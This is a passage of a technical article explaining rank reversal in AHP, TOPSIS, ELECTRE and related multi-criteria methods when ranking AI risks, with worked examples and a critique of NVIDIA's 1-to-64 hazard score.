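AHP divides each rating by its column total and then averages across the criteria. With three entries, false information scores (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3 = 0.451 and misaligned AI scores (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3 = 0.470. With four entries, false information scores (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27)/3 = 0.365 and misaligned AI scores (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27)/3 = 0.289. Adding the fourth entry moves false information above misaligned AI, although every comparison between the two is unchanged.

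This happens because each score is divided by its column total. Adding D, which has a severity of 9 and a likelihood of 1, raises the severity total from 11 to 20 but the likelihood total only from 11 to 12. Each point of severity therefore loses almost half its value in the final score, while each point of likelihood keeps most of it. Misaligned AI loses more than false information because most of its score came from severity, while most of false information's score came from likelihood.

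The lead in this example was narrow, but adding a copy can also reverse a wider one. If false information were rated 4 instead of 8 for difficulty of detection, misaligned AI would start ahead by 0.52 to 0.40. Adding the copy would still put false information ahead, by 0.325 to 0.308.

The effect also depends on which hazard the analyst splits. Adding a copy of the false information entry would put misaligned AI further ahead, at 0.38 to 0.28. Entries with similar profiles lower one another's scores. If a register divides its severe but unlikely hazards finely and leaves its common, milder ones in broad groups, AHP will tend to push the severe ones down the list. Adding scores by family creates the opposite bias, because B and D together have 0.58, more than the 0.47 that B had alone.

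### Dyer's objection

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called AHP's rankings arbitrary. Dyer blamed the assumption that people can weight the criteria without reference to the options being ranked, and wrote that nearly all published uses of AHP had made this assumption.

In the example, the experts agreed that severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection were equally important. With three entries, one extra point of likelihood made up for one point less of severity. With four, it makes up for 1.67 points less (20 divided by 12). The experts did not agree to this change and would probably not notice it. To keep the original trade-offs, the analyst would have to change the weights from a third each to 0.41 for severity, 0.25 for likelihood and 0.34 for difficulty of detection. Misaligned AI would then lead again, by 0.320 to 0.307, the same ratio as with three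 entries.

So "severity is as important as likelihood" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how much of each. To fix this, Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, an older approach in which each weight applies to a stated range of values. Experts would compare, say, a rise from no deaths to a thousand with a rise in yearly probability from 1% to 20%. Adding another hazard within those ranges would not change the weights.

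### The case for allowing reversal

Saaty and Luis Vargas rejected the charge that rank reversal was a mistake, replying in 1984 that a change in the set of options can legitimately change the decision (recounted in Mazurek and Calvo, 2025, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*). Patrick Harker and Vargas defended the method against Dyer in 1990. Critics appeal to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on a third. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella describe rank reversal as a clear contradiction of this principle.

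The best argument against the principle is that an option can be valuable because it is scarce. A firm that needs one French speaker may rank a bilingual candidate first, then prefer a good accountant once a second bilingual candidate applies, because the first is no longer hard to replace. If people value rarity, a method that lowers the score of anything with a copy reflects their preferences.

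A hazard such as a misaligned AI system, by contrast, would do the same damage whether it had one line in the register or two. If D is only a second description of B, the hazards haven't changed. If D is a separate hazard of the same kind, the total danger is greater, but B is as dangerous as before. Neither case justifies moving B below false information.

Scarcity does matter when an organisation ranks treatments. Once a company has paid for one filter against leaked personal data, a second filter that catches the same leaks is worth little. An organisation might also prefer to work on hazards that others neglect, in which case it should make neglect a criterion and have people rate it instead of relying on a side effect of the column totals.

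Another defence is that new options bring new information, but this doesn't apply to Belton and Gear's example, where no one revises anything. A shopper who sees a third car may learn what good brakes cost and change their mind about the first two. Experts who see dangerous capabilities listed separately might likewise realise that they had underestimated misalignment or counted one danger twice. They should then change their ratings, and the new ranking would reflect what they had learned.

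Mazurek and Calvo recommend screening for near-duplicates, or grouping them, before the comparisons begin. This is good practice, but AI risks rarely come as exact copies. Slattery and colleagues split their misalignment entry because a capability and a behaviour are different, even though the two could get similar ratings. Screening also fails to prevent reversals that involve no copy. Suppose the register still has its original three entries and the experts raise the severity of toxic content from 1 to 3. Toxic content stays far behind in third place, at 0.13, but the severity total rises from 11 to 13, and false information now leads misaligned AI by 0.447 to 0.428. People will often re-rate entries in a register they keep up to date.

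*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal does not invalidate the method, but users have to identify the situations that suit it. The version that divides by column totals seems unsuited to ranking hazards by how dangerous they are.

### Three repairs

The usual repairs are to divide each rating by the largest one instead of by the total, to rate each hazard against a fixed standard, and to multiply ratings instead of adding them. The table shows what each repair does to Belton and Gear's ratings. The last column replaces the copy with a hazard rated twice as severe as misaligned AI and 1 on each of the other two criteria.

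| Method | Three entries | Copy of B added | More severe hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the column total | A 0.45, B 0.47 | A 0.37, B 0.29 | A 0.40, B 0.29 |
| Divide by the largest rating | A 0.67, B 0.70 | A 0.67, B 0.70 | A 0.65, B 0.54 |
| Rate on a fixed scale from 0 to 20 | A 0.30, B 0.32 | A 0.30, B 0.32 | A 0.30, B 0.32 |
| Multiply, then take the cube root | A 4.16, B 4.33 | A 4.16, B 4.33 | A 4.16, B 4.33 |

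Some methods divide each rating by the largest rating on that criterion. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018) credits Belton and Gear with a new normalisation to fix rank reversal, while Mazurek and Calvo credit Saaty and Vargas with the "ideal mode", in which the best option on each criterion sets the standard. Adding a copy of a hazard leaves the existing scores unchanged because the copy's ratings cannot exceed the original's. Adding a new hazard also leaves them unchanged if it stays below the current maximum on every criterion.

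The protection ends when a new hazard sets a new maximum. In the last column of the table, the top severity rises from 9 to 18, every other severity score halves, and misaligned AI falls behind false information. (The new hazard is 18 times as severe as false information, which is beyond the range of a single comparison on Saaty's scale but possible with a direct rating.) Saaty and Vargas pointed out this weakness in Belton and Gear's version. It is awkward for AI risks, where people add entries because a new capability looks worse than anything already listed. Removing the most severe hazard, perhaps because the organisation has dealt with it, can also change the order of the remaining hazards.

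Barzilai and Golany argue that no normalisation can prevent rank reversal, because normalising means adjusting each number according to the others. They are right under that definition, and the solution is to stop adjusting a risk's numbers according to which other risks are in the register.

An organisation can rate each hazard against fixed standards, for example 10 for a thousand deaths and 20 for a million, so that the other hazards have no effect on its score. The organisation then gives up the pairwise comparisons that make AHP attractive, and it has to choose the levels and their numbers, which again raises the question of what the numbers mean. The top level also has to be high enough to cover hazards added later. If a new hazard is worse than level 20, the organisation can give it a 20 and understate it, or extend the scale and risk the same rank reversal as before. Fixed standards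 cannot stop experts from judging a familiar hazard more leniently after reading about a worse one, although the change in score would then reflect a change in the experts' opinion.

**Multiplicative AHP.** Barzilai and Golany first tried averaging the comparison ratios across the criteria with the arithmetic mean. False information is 1/9 as severe as misaligned AI, 9 times as likely and 8/9 as hard to detect, for an average of 3.33. The reverse comparison gives 9, 1/9 and 9/8, for an average of 3.41. Each hazard would be more than three times as important as the other, so they used the geometric mean instead. The cube root of 1/9 × 9 × 8/9 is 0.96, and the reverse comparison gives the reciprocal, 1.04.

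The calculation for A and B uses only the comparisons between A and B, so adding a fourth hazard cannot affect it. Barzilai and Golany prove that this holds for any number of hazards and any criterion weights, and that consistent comparisons stay consistent when combined. They add that extending the result to a full hierarchy, with criteria divided into sub-criteria, needs more work. The repair also suits hazards because, if probability and loss are the only criteria and have equal weight, multiplying them ranks hazards by expected loss.

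It still assumes that the comparisons are consistent. Suppose an expert has two hazards and calls A twice as severe as B. Three new hazards then enter the register, and the expert calls each as severe as A but half as severe as B. The product of A's row in the matrix is 2 and that of B's row is 4, so B now has the higher weight. The consistency ratio is only about 0.055, well within the usual limit. This reversal is easier to defend than Belton and Gear's, since the new answers all suggest that B is worse than A. Indirect evidence has outweighed a direct judgement, as in Korhonen's defence of the eigenvector, and the sensible next step is to ask the expert again.

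Of the three, fixed standards or multiplication seem best for a register that will keep growing, if the ratings are good enough to support them. TOPSIS and other alternatives to AHP have their own versions of the problem.

### Reversal without a new entry

Mazurek and Calvo found a kind of reversal that occurs without any change to the list. Their example comes from a NASA manual on the design of living quarters for Gateway, a space station planned for lunar orbit. Astronauts compared 20 features of the station in pairs, marking only which was more important or whether they tied. NASA then converted "more important" to 2, "less important" to 0.5 and a tie to 1, and calculated the weights with AHP.

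Numbers other than 2 would have expressed the same answers. Mazurek and Calvo tried values from 2 to 7 on the first six features. With a 2, the eigenvector method ranks trash removal (0.163) just ahead of a table for the main room (0.162). With a 6, it ranks the table (0.147) ahead of trash removal (0.137). The order changes somewhere between 3 and 4, although the astronauts' answers stay the same.

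The geometric mean method gives the two features equal weights at every value. Mazurek and Calvo prove that strengthening all the preferences in this way never changes the method's ranking. The change raises every entry in the matrix to the same positive power, which raises every weight to that power before rescaling, so the larger of two weights stays larger.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the two features are almost level and an analyst who observed the consistency limit would never reach the reversal. The consistency ratio is 0.08 with a 2, which passes, but by the same calculation it is about 0.21 with a 3, 0.35 with a 4 and 0.62 with a 6, which all fail. The example perhaps casts more doubt on the consistency ratio, because the same ticks and ties pass or fail depending on a number that the astronauts never saw. An analyst could get a panel's contradictory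 answers through the check by choosing a small number.

A survey about AI risks could easily have this problem. Researchers comparing all 24 subdomains might prefer to ask people only which of two risks is worse, because that is quicker than asking for a number from 1 to 9. They would then have to choose a number to represent "worse". They could calculate the weights with several numbers, or use the geometric mean, which gives the same order whichever number they choose.

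### Splitting a hazard into real parts

The copy in Belton and Gear's example has the same ratings as the original. Splitting a real register entry usually divides a hazard into smaller ones, which can reorder the list even when the ranking method is immune to rank reversal.

The invented firm introduced earlier had an expected loss of $1.0m a year from unfair screening, $0.8m from data leaks and $0.4m from a network break-in. Suppose it splits unfair screening into age discrimination and sex discrimination, each with a probability of 10% and a loss of $5m. Each part now has an expected loss of $0.5m, so data leaks move to the top of the ranking. The arithmetic is correct, but the firm's hiring tool is as unfair as before, and someone who looked only at the top entry would now treat data leaks first.

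A weighted sum can also mislead in the other direction, by ranking the parts of a split hazard too high. Suppose the firm split unfair screening into ten parts by the group affected, each with a probability of 2% and the same loss and detection time as before. Each part has an expected loss of $0.1m. Splitting the hazard reduces only the points for probability, so under the firm's original weights each part still scores 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.465. All ten parts would rank above the data leak, which scores 0.42, although the leak's expected loss is eight times that of each part.

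The firm needs a rule for how finely to divide a hazard, because no normalisation can settle this. One option is to rank at a fixed level, such as the repository's seven domains, and add up the expected losses within each domain. This works for dollars or deaths, provided no loss appears under two headings, but scores from 1 to 9 cannot be added up. Another option is to rank treatments. If one audit of the hiring tool would remove all ten kinds of unfair screening, it would prevent an expected loss of $1.0m a year, however many entries the register has for them. Where neither option is possible, the firm can at least merge the entries it was unsure about splitting, rerun the ranking and check whether the top few places change.

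## Rank changes in TOPSIS and other alternatives to AHP

Switching from AHP to another method may not avoid rank reversal, because researchers have found it in most of the obvious alternatives. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) gives numerical examples of reversals in weighted sums and in TOPSIS, probably the best-known distance-based method. Mazurek and Calvo add PROMETHEE and ELECTRE, which compare options in pairs, to the list. Hamel and Kostner (2024), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, write that some type of reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method.

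### TOPSIS step by step

Hwang and Yoon introduced TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) in 1981. It ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones, a perfect option and a worthless one. In a ranking of hazards, "perfect" means most dangerous, so "upper and lower reference points" are clearer names for the two.

The analyst first divides each rating by the square root of the sum of the squared ratings in its column (vector normalisation), then multiplies it by the criterion weight. The highest values in each column make up the upper reference point, and the lowest values make up the lower one. The analyst then measures the straight-line distance from each hazard to both points. A hazard's score is its distance to the lower point divided by the sum of the two distances, and ranges from 0 (least dangerous) to 1 (most dangerous).

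This example uses three invented hazards, each rated from 1 to 5 on likelihood and severity. H1 is rare but severe, H2 is common but mild, and H3 is in between. The two criteria have equal weights, which shrink every distance by the same factor and therefore cancel out of the scores.

| Hazard | Likelihood, severity | Normalised ratings | Distance to upper point | Distance to lower point | Score |
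|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1, 5 | 0.196, 0.811 | 0.588 | 0.487 | 0.453 |
| H2 | 4, 2 | 0.784, 0.324 | 0.487 | 0.588 | 0.547 |
| H3 | 3, 3 | 0.588, 0.487 | 0.379 | 0.424 | 0.528 |

The order is H2, H3, H1. Adding H4, a frequent but trivial hazard with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, changes the scores to 0.533 for H1, 0.500 for H3, 0.473 for H2 and 0.467 for H4. H1, the rare, severe hazard, moves from last place to first.

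H4 does this by changing how much each criterion counts. Its likelihood of 5 raises the divisor for likelihood from 5.10 to 7.14, while its severity of 1 hardly changes the divisor for severity. That score is also the new minimum for severity, which moves the lower reference point. The gap between the two reference points shrinks from 0.588 to 0.560 on likelihood and grows from 0.487 to 0.641 on severity. Severity now separates the hazards more than likelihood does, which favours H1.

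AHP produces the same two orders as TOPSIS in this example. Dividing the ratings by their column totals and averaging ranks the hazards H2, H3, H1 before H4 is added and H1, H3, H2, H4 afterwards. The example is delicate because each hazard's ratings add up to 6, so a plain average of the raw ratings would tie all four. The differences between their TOPSIS scores come entirely from the normalisation and the distance formula.

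Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, worked out when adding an option can swap two existing ones in a version of TOPSIS that divides by the largest rating instead. If the new option only raises the maximum on one criterion, two options can swap only if their scores are close and the leader is the stronger of the two on that criterion. In their example, two fighter aircraft score 0.3800 and 0.3776, and they change places once a new aircraft beats the previous best on the second criterion by about 20%. H2 and H1 were much further apart, at 0.547 and 0.453, but this condition does not cover their case because H4 changed a minimum as well as a maximum. Dividing by the largest rating would not have preserved the order of the three hazards either. H2 would have led with 0.556 before H4 was added, and all four hazards would have tied at 0.500 afterward.

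Shih and colleagues object to many published examples of reversal because the options in them are non-dominated, meaning that no option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one. Different weights could then put different options first, so they doubt that such examples show reversal. The objection also applies to H1, H2, H3 and H4, but in this example the weights stayed the same and only the list of options changed. Shih and colleagues also point out that TOPSIS never reverses a pair in which one option dominates the other, so excluding pairs without dominance would exclude every reversal TOPSIS can produce.

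### An audit of 27 published examples

Constructed examples cannot show how often ordinary data produce reversals. In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) reproduced 27 published worked examples from 20 multi-criteria methods, using the original data and normalisation, and applied three tests for reversals to each. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) had proposed the tests in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, but Cabral and colleagues found no software that fully implemented them.

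The degradation test replaces an option that is not in first place with a worse one, which should not change the leader. The ranking of the three hazards above can fail this test. If the experts lower H1's severity from 5 to 4, H1 remains last, but H3 overtakes H2 for first place, by 0.616 to 0.613.

The transitivity test runs the method on every pair of options separately. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. The recomposition test combines the pairwise results into one ranking and compares it with the ranking of the full list. When TOPSIS compares two hazards at a time, it ranks H3 above both H2 and H1, and H2 above H1. These results pass the transitivity test but fail the recomposition test, because they give the order H3, H2, H1, while the full list had H2 first.

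In the audit, the top-ranked option stayed first in the degradation test in 26 of the 27 examples (96.3%). Four examples (14.8%) failed the transitivity test, and 13 (48.1%) failed the recomposition test. Any example that fails the transitivity test also fails the recomposition test, so in the other nine, the pairwise rankings were transitive but disagreed with the full ranking. Cabral and colleagues trace this pattern to methods that calculate their normalisation or reference points from every option on the list, as TOPSIS does.

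They also examined one dataset in detail, a TOPSIS ranking of nine cryptocurrencies on six measures of return and risk. Bitcoin came first and stayed there under every degradation. But among the next three, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB. No ranking can agree with all three results. The same cycle appeared with both 7-day and 15-day windows, so the choice of window did not cause it.

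The recomposition result is the most relevant one for a risk register. Ties aside, an example that fails has at least two options that swap places when ranked without the others. So about half of the examples contained a pair whose order depended on what else was being ranked, even though the methods' developers had chosen the examples to demonstrate their methods.

The audit cannot show how often this happens in practice. Even a random sample of 27 methods would put the failure rate anywhere between about 31% and 66%, and this sample was not random. Several of the methods are closely related, including four variants of one method. The audit also counts a swap between the bottom two options as a failure, the same as a change in the top option. The 96.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because Cabral and colleagues kept their degradations small, limiting most of them to the gap between an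 option and the one ranked below it. They also did not add new options in the audit, although that is how a risk register usually changes. Their software includes a separate check, following Belton and Gear, that adds a copy of an existing option, but they left its detailed treatment for later work.

### ELECTRE and PROMETHEE

ELECTRE, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, compares hazards in pairs. One hazard "outranks" another if the criteria on which it is at least as serious carry enough total weight, and if the other does not exceed it by too much on any single criterion. The analyst sets the thresholds for both conditions, which also determine whether the outranking is strong or weak. ELECTRE II and III then build a ranking from these pairwise results.

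Wang and Triantaphyllou show how that last step causes problems. Suppose hazard X strongly outranks Z, Y weakly outranks Z, and the comparison between X and Y favors neither. ELECTRE II ranks them X, Y, Z, because X outranks Z more strongly than Y does. If the experts then decide that Z is less serious than they thought, Y may strongly outrank Z too, which leaves X and Y tied even though the experts' views of X and Y haven't changed. Something similar happened when Wang and Triantaphyllou took a real comparison of five sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland and lowered every rating of the third-placed site by one point. The leading site then tied with the runner-up for first place.

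A second cause is that ELECTRE II divides the margins between options by the largest difference anywhere in the table, so a change to one option can alter the comparisons between others. In tests on randomly generated problems, Wang and Triantaphyllou found that reversals usually became more frequent as the number of options grew, so long lists of AI risks may be more prone to them.

PROMETHEE also compares hazards in pairs, but scores each one by its average margin over all the others. In the simplest version, the worse hazard in a pair on each criterion gets that criterion's full weight. Suppose severity has a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, and X is more severe but less likely than Y. X has a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over Y and ranks first. Then a third hazard, Z, is added, which is less severe than both, less likely than Y and more likely than X. X beats Z by 0.2, while Y beats it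 by 1.0. X's average margin stays at 0.2, but Y's rises from −0.2 to 0.4, so Y now ranks first because it beats Z by more than X does.

### What a reversal means

Wang and Triantaphyllou treat rank reversals as a defect. They accept that the tie between X and Y follows from ELECTRE II's rules, but see no legitimate reason for the top-ranked option to change when a lower-ranked one gets worse. They also warn that such rules leave a ranking open to manipulation. A company could make one AI hazard look less urgent by editing other entries in the register, without changing that hazard's ratings.

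Roy, who developed several of the ELECTRE methods, responded to this criticism with Figueira in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"* (2009). They acknowledged that it identified limitations of ELECTRE II and III but argued for interpreting the results differently. As Cabral and colleagues summarise the position, ordinal ratings determine some preferences only poorly, and the purpose of a decision aid is not to uncover a pre-existing true ranking. On this view, an unstable order means that the evidence does not settle the ranking. This is a reasonable reading of X and Y, which the method found equal when it compared them directly. But it requires the organisation to report a tie or say that the hazards are not comparable, as ELECTRE permits, because a numbered list of priorities would hide the uncertainty.

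Hamel and Kostner use rank reversals as information. Their method ranks an option by how many others it beats under the weights least favourable to it. Adding five weak options can raise a conventional option from rank 1 to rank 6 (higher is better in their scheme), while an unusual one stays at 2. They suggest removing every option that the leader dominates and ranking the rest again, to find options that scored poorly only because they were unlike the others. For AI risks, this might reveal a novel hazard that had ranked low because the list contained many similar, familiar ones.

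A more practical school, which Cabral and colleagues associate with a 2020 paper by Yang, sets the philosophy aside and designs methods whose rankings cannot reverse. This makes sense for a register that changes every few months, because managers need to know that a hazard's rank changed for a reason to do with that hazard. But an alphabetical list of hazards would never reverse either, so stability alone doesn't show that a ranking is good.

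### Studies of AI that use these methods

DEMATEL, the Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, ranks items by how strongly they influence one another. Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025), in *Navigating ethical minefields*, applied it to 14 ethical risks of generative AI. Fifteen developers, 15 end users and 15 policymakers rated how strongly each risk influences each of the others, using a six-point scale from "no influence" to "very high influence". Rating every ordered pair of 14 risks takes 182 judgements.

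The "grey" version of the method turns each verbal answer into a range of numbers to allow for uncertainty, and later reduces the range to a single number. The analyst scales the resulting table and adds up direct and indirect influence, so if bias in the data affects outputs and biased outputs affect misuse, the bias in the data also counts as an influence on misuse. A risk's prominence is the total influence it gives and receives. The difference between the influence it gives and the influence it receives shows whether it is mainly a cause or an effect.

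All three groups rated toxic output and improper use as highly prominent. For developers, the link from toxic output to improper use was the strongest in the study. Jonnala and colleagues emphasise how much the groups differed on malicious prompts, data bias and output bias, but their chart suggests a simpler pattern, in which developers differ from the other two groups. Developers' distance from each of those groups ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8, while the distance between end users and policymakers is below 0.1 for all 14 risks.

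Prominence measures how strongly a risk is connected to the others, so a risk can rank high without causing much harm, and its rank can depend on which other risks are listed. Suppose toxic output influences only improper use, with a strength of 2, and data bias influences only output bias, with a strength of 3. Data bias is more prominent. If the researchers split improper use into phishing and fake news, and toxic output influences each with a strength of 2, toxic output's total rises to 4 and it ranks above data bias. These numbers are made up, and there is no evidence that the study's ranking has this problem. But Jonnala and colleagues report no stability test that could rule it out. They could run one without collecting new data, by deleting each risk in turn from their tables and recalculating the prominence of the other 13.

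Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026), in *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration*, did test their results, but in a different way. They studied how ready municipal administrations are to adopt AI, using pairwise comparisons from 59 experts to set the criterion weights. They then ranked three real organisations and five invented profiles with five methods: a weighted sum, a weighted product, WASPAS (a blend of those two), TOPSIS, and DEX, which sorts options into classes by rules.

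The five rankings agreed closely. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.9655. Every method put the three real organisations in the same order. The disagreements were in the middle of the table:

| Organisation | Weighted sum | Weighted product | WASPAS | DEX | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 2 (real) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
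| Synthetic 3 ("maybe" on every criterion) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Synthetic 5 (mixed answers) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4 |

Any "no" sharply lowers an organisation's score under the weighted product, so that method ranks the profile with "maybe" throughout more highly. Under the weighted sum and TOPSIS, strengths can make up for weaknesses. The coefficient falls to about 0.33 when calculated for these three organisations alone. The overall figure is high partly because the set includes one profile with "yes" on every criterion and another with "no" on every criterion, which any sensible method would put first and last. WASPAS is also half weighted sum and half weighted product, so its agreement with those two methods adds little evidence.

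Pevcin and colleagues conclude that the rankings are robust and relatively insensitive to the choice of method. This is fair for the top and bottom places, but agreement between methods doesn't show that the rankings are stable. All five methods used the same AHP weights, so their agreement cannot reveal a mistake in those weights. The study also didn't add or remove an organisation to see whether the others kept their order. Two methods can agree on every list and still both change the order of existing entries when a new one is added, as AHP and TOPSIS did when H4 was added to the register.

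### Fixed reference ranges

The usual repair for TOPSIS, as for AHP, is to use fixed standards, which here means not taking the reference points from the list. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes one variant, R-TOPSIS, in which the analyst specifies a minimum and a maximum for each criterion in advance. The method normalises scores using only these limits, which also define the reference points. Shih and colleagues conclude that fixing the reference points is necessary and sufficient to eliminate this kind of reversal in TOPSIS.

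However, the choice of limits can determine the ranking. With a fixed range of 1 to 5 on both criteria, all four hazards in the earlier example score 0.500. With a range of 0 to 5, H3 leads with 0.600, H2 scores 0.586, and H1 and H4 tie at 0.560. Under either range, adding or removing a hazard such as H4 doesn't change the other hazards' scores. The first range treats a rating of 1 as no danger and the second treats it as a little danger, but a scale of labels numbered from 1 to 5 doesn't specify which is meant.

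The limits must also leave room for worse hazards added later, as with any fixed scale. But if the range is very wide, the real options may fall within a small part of it. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grading scale from 0 to 100 on which all the observed marks lie between 15 and 40.

Their own method lets the decision-maker veto unacceptable options and cap ratings at a desired level, so that one extreme value cannot distort the rest. The cap suits purchases, where performance beyond what the buyer needs may add no value. It would be wrong for hazards, because a million deaths would count as no worse than the number at which the cap was set.

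Other methods avoid reversal but have similar drawbacks. SPOTIS measures distances from reference points that the user fixes, so its results depend heavily on that choice. In COMET, experts judge a set of typical combinations of ratings, and real options are scored against those judgements. With three levels on each of five criteria, experts must judge 243 combinations, far more than the number of hazards in most registers.

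## NVIDIA's 1-to-64 hazard score

An organisation can avoid most rank reversal by rating each hazard against fixed levels and multiplying the ratings. The chipmaker NVIDIA uses nearly this method in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the safety framework for its most capable AI models, which applies from August 2025. Each hazard's score, from 1 to 64, depends only on its own ratings. The score's problems come from the numbers assigned to the ratings and from a missing criterion.

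When the framework came out, NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which the framework defines as general-purpose models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones. NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model released in June 2026, as "frontier-scale". It is unclear whether Nemotron 3 Ultra meets the framework's definition or whether NVIDIA scored the model's hazards in this way.

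### Five ratings and a formula

Simkin and colleagues define risk as likelihood × severity × observability. A hazard gets more points for observability the harder it is to notice or predict. Severity and observability have two parts each, which gives the full formula:

score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Rating | Levels and points |
|---|---|---|
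| Likelihood | Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Severity | Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Observability | Detectability | Latent faults 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Observability | Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

The mildest possible hazard scores 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the worst scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Each rating corresponds to something an engineer can change. For example, filters on users' prompts make a hazard less frequent, watermarks make AI-generated content easier to detect, and withdrawing a faulty model shortens the harm.

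### How the numbers decide the order

All five scales are ordinal. Simkin and colleagues do not explain why a permanent hazard should get twice as many points as an intermittent one, and someone else could reasonably have chosen other numbers.

Hazards X and Y are invented examples. Hazard X is a bias that builds up in a system that decides benefit claims. It has a low probability and is permanent, gradual, latent and random. Hazard Y is users tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. It has a high probability and is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform.

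| Numbers used | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's | 2 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 20 | 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16 |
| 1, 2, 3 instead of 0.5, 1, 2 | 2 × (3 + 1) × (3 + 3) = 48 | 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 for frequency | 2 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 20 | 8 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 32 |

X ranks first with NVIDIA's numbers and Y ranks first with either alternative. X has three top ratings, which each count twice as much as a middle rating under NVIDIA's numbers but only 1.5 times as much with 1, 2 and 3. The last row is a reasonable alternative because it extends to frequency the doubling that NVIDIA already uses for the other four ratings. Real probabilities could be much further apart than doubling implies. If "high" means one chance in two and "very low" means one in 10,000, the true ratio is 5,000, while NVIDIA's numbers give 4.

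### Thirty-six scores and a 49

The five ratings can combine in 324 ways but produce only 36 different scores: 1, 1.5, 2, 2.25, 2.5, 3, 3.75, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 6.25, 6.75, 7.5, 8, 9, 10, 11.25, 12, 12.5, 13.5, 15, 16, 18, 18.75, 20, 22.5, 24, 25, 27, 30, 32, 36, 40, 48 and 64. Only four scores are in the upper half of the range, above 32, and only 18 of the 324 combinations produce them.

Simkin and colleagues include a template for recording an analysis. Its example is a model that people could use to spread disinformation. The hazard score starts at 49, which the formula cannot produce. It falls to 5 after three controls, which block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add hidden watermarks.

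The impossible score of 49 may mean very little, because the table only illustrates a form and the 49 could be a placeholder. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has given a real hazard an impossible score. But the example also implies that the controls are very effective. They reduce likelihood, speed of onset and detectability, but do not change duration or predictability. From 48, the nearest possible score, they can lower the score to 5 only if the hazard's frequency falls from "high probability" to "very low probability". From 64, they cannot lower it below 6.25.

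### The risk priority number

NVIDIA's score closely resembles a much older one from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a product or process can fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch). They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number of up to 1,000. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates FMEA to 1949 and says that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

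Bowles published a critique of the number in 2003. A later journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), lists four problems: the number uses ordinal ratings as quantities, its scale has gaps, very different failures can get the same value, and its sensitivity to small changes varies.

All four problems apply to NVIDIA's score. Hazards X and Y show the first, and the second appears because no hazard can score 49. Different hazards can also get the same score. A hazard with a very low probability and the worst rating on everything else scores 16, as does hazard Y, which has a high probability and a middle rating on everything else. Sensitivity varies too, because moving up one level of frequency adds 1 point to a hazard with the lowest ratings elsewhere and 16 points to one with the highest.

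Varying sensitivity is the weakest of these complaints, because with real probabilities and losses, an extra percentage point of probability should matter more when the loss is larger. Varying sensitivity becomes a problem when the size of each step is arbitrary.

The car industry stopped using the risk priority number in its main handbook in 2019. The US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019) announced a joint edition with the German car industry association, VDA, that replaced the number with "action priority". Engineers look up each combination of ratings in a table, which assigns it a high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 120, but the first could kill someone and gets a high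 priority, while customers would barely notice the second, which gets a low one.

Renumbering the levels would not affect a table like this, but a committee still has to decide what goes in each cell. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) had already proposed a method that ranks failures from qualitative ratings without converting them into numbers.

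The industry's decision is weaker evidence against multiplication than it may seem. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the German association's quality centre, attributes the joint handbook mainly to confusion among suppliers who had to use two sets of rating tables. According to Quality Digest (2020), the previous approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its multiplied score. A 2021 standard from SAE, the vehicle engineers' society, still allows either method.

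Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. Acting on high and medium priorities instead of using a threshold of 100 did not change how many failures needed action, though it can change which ones do.

### A fuzzy version for buying AI

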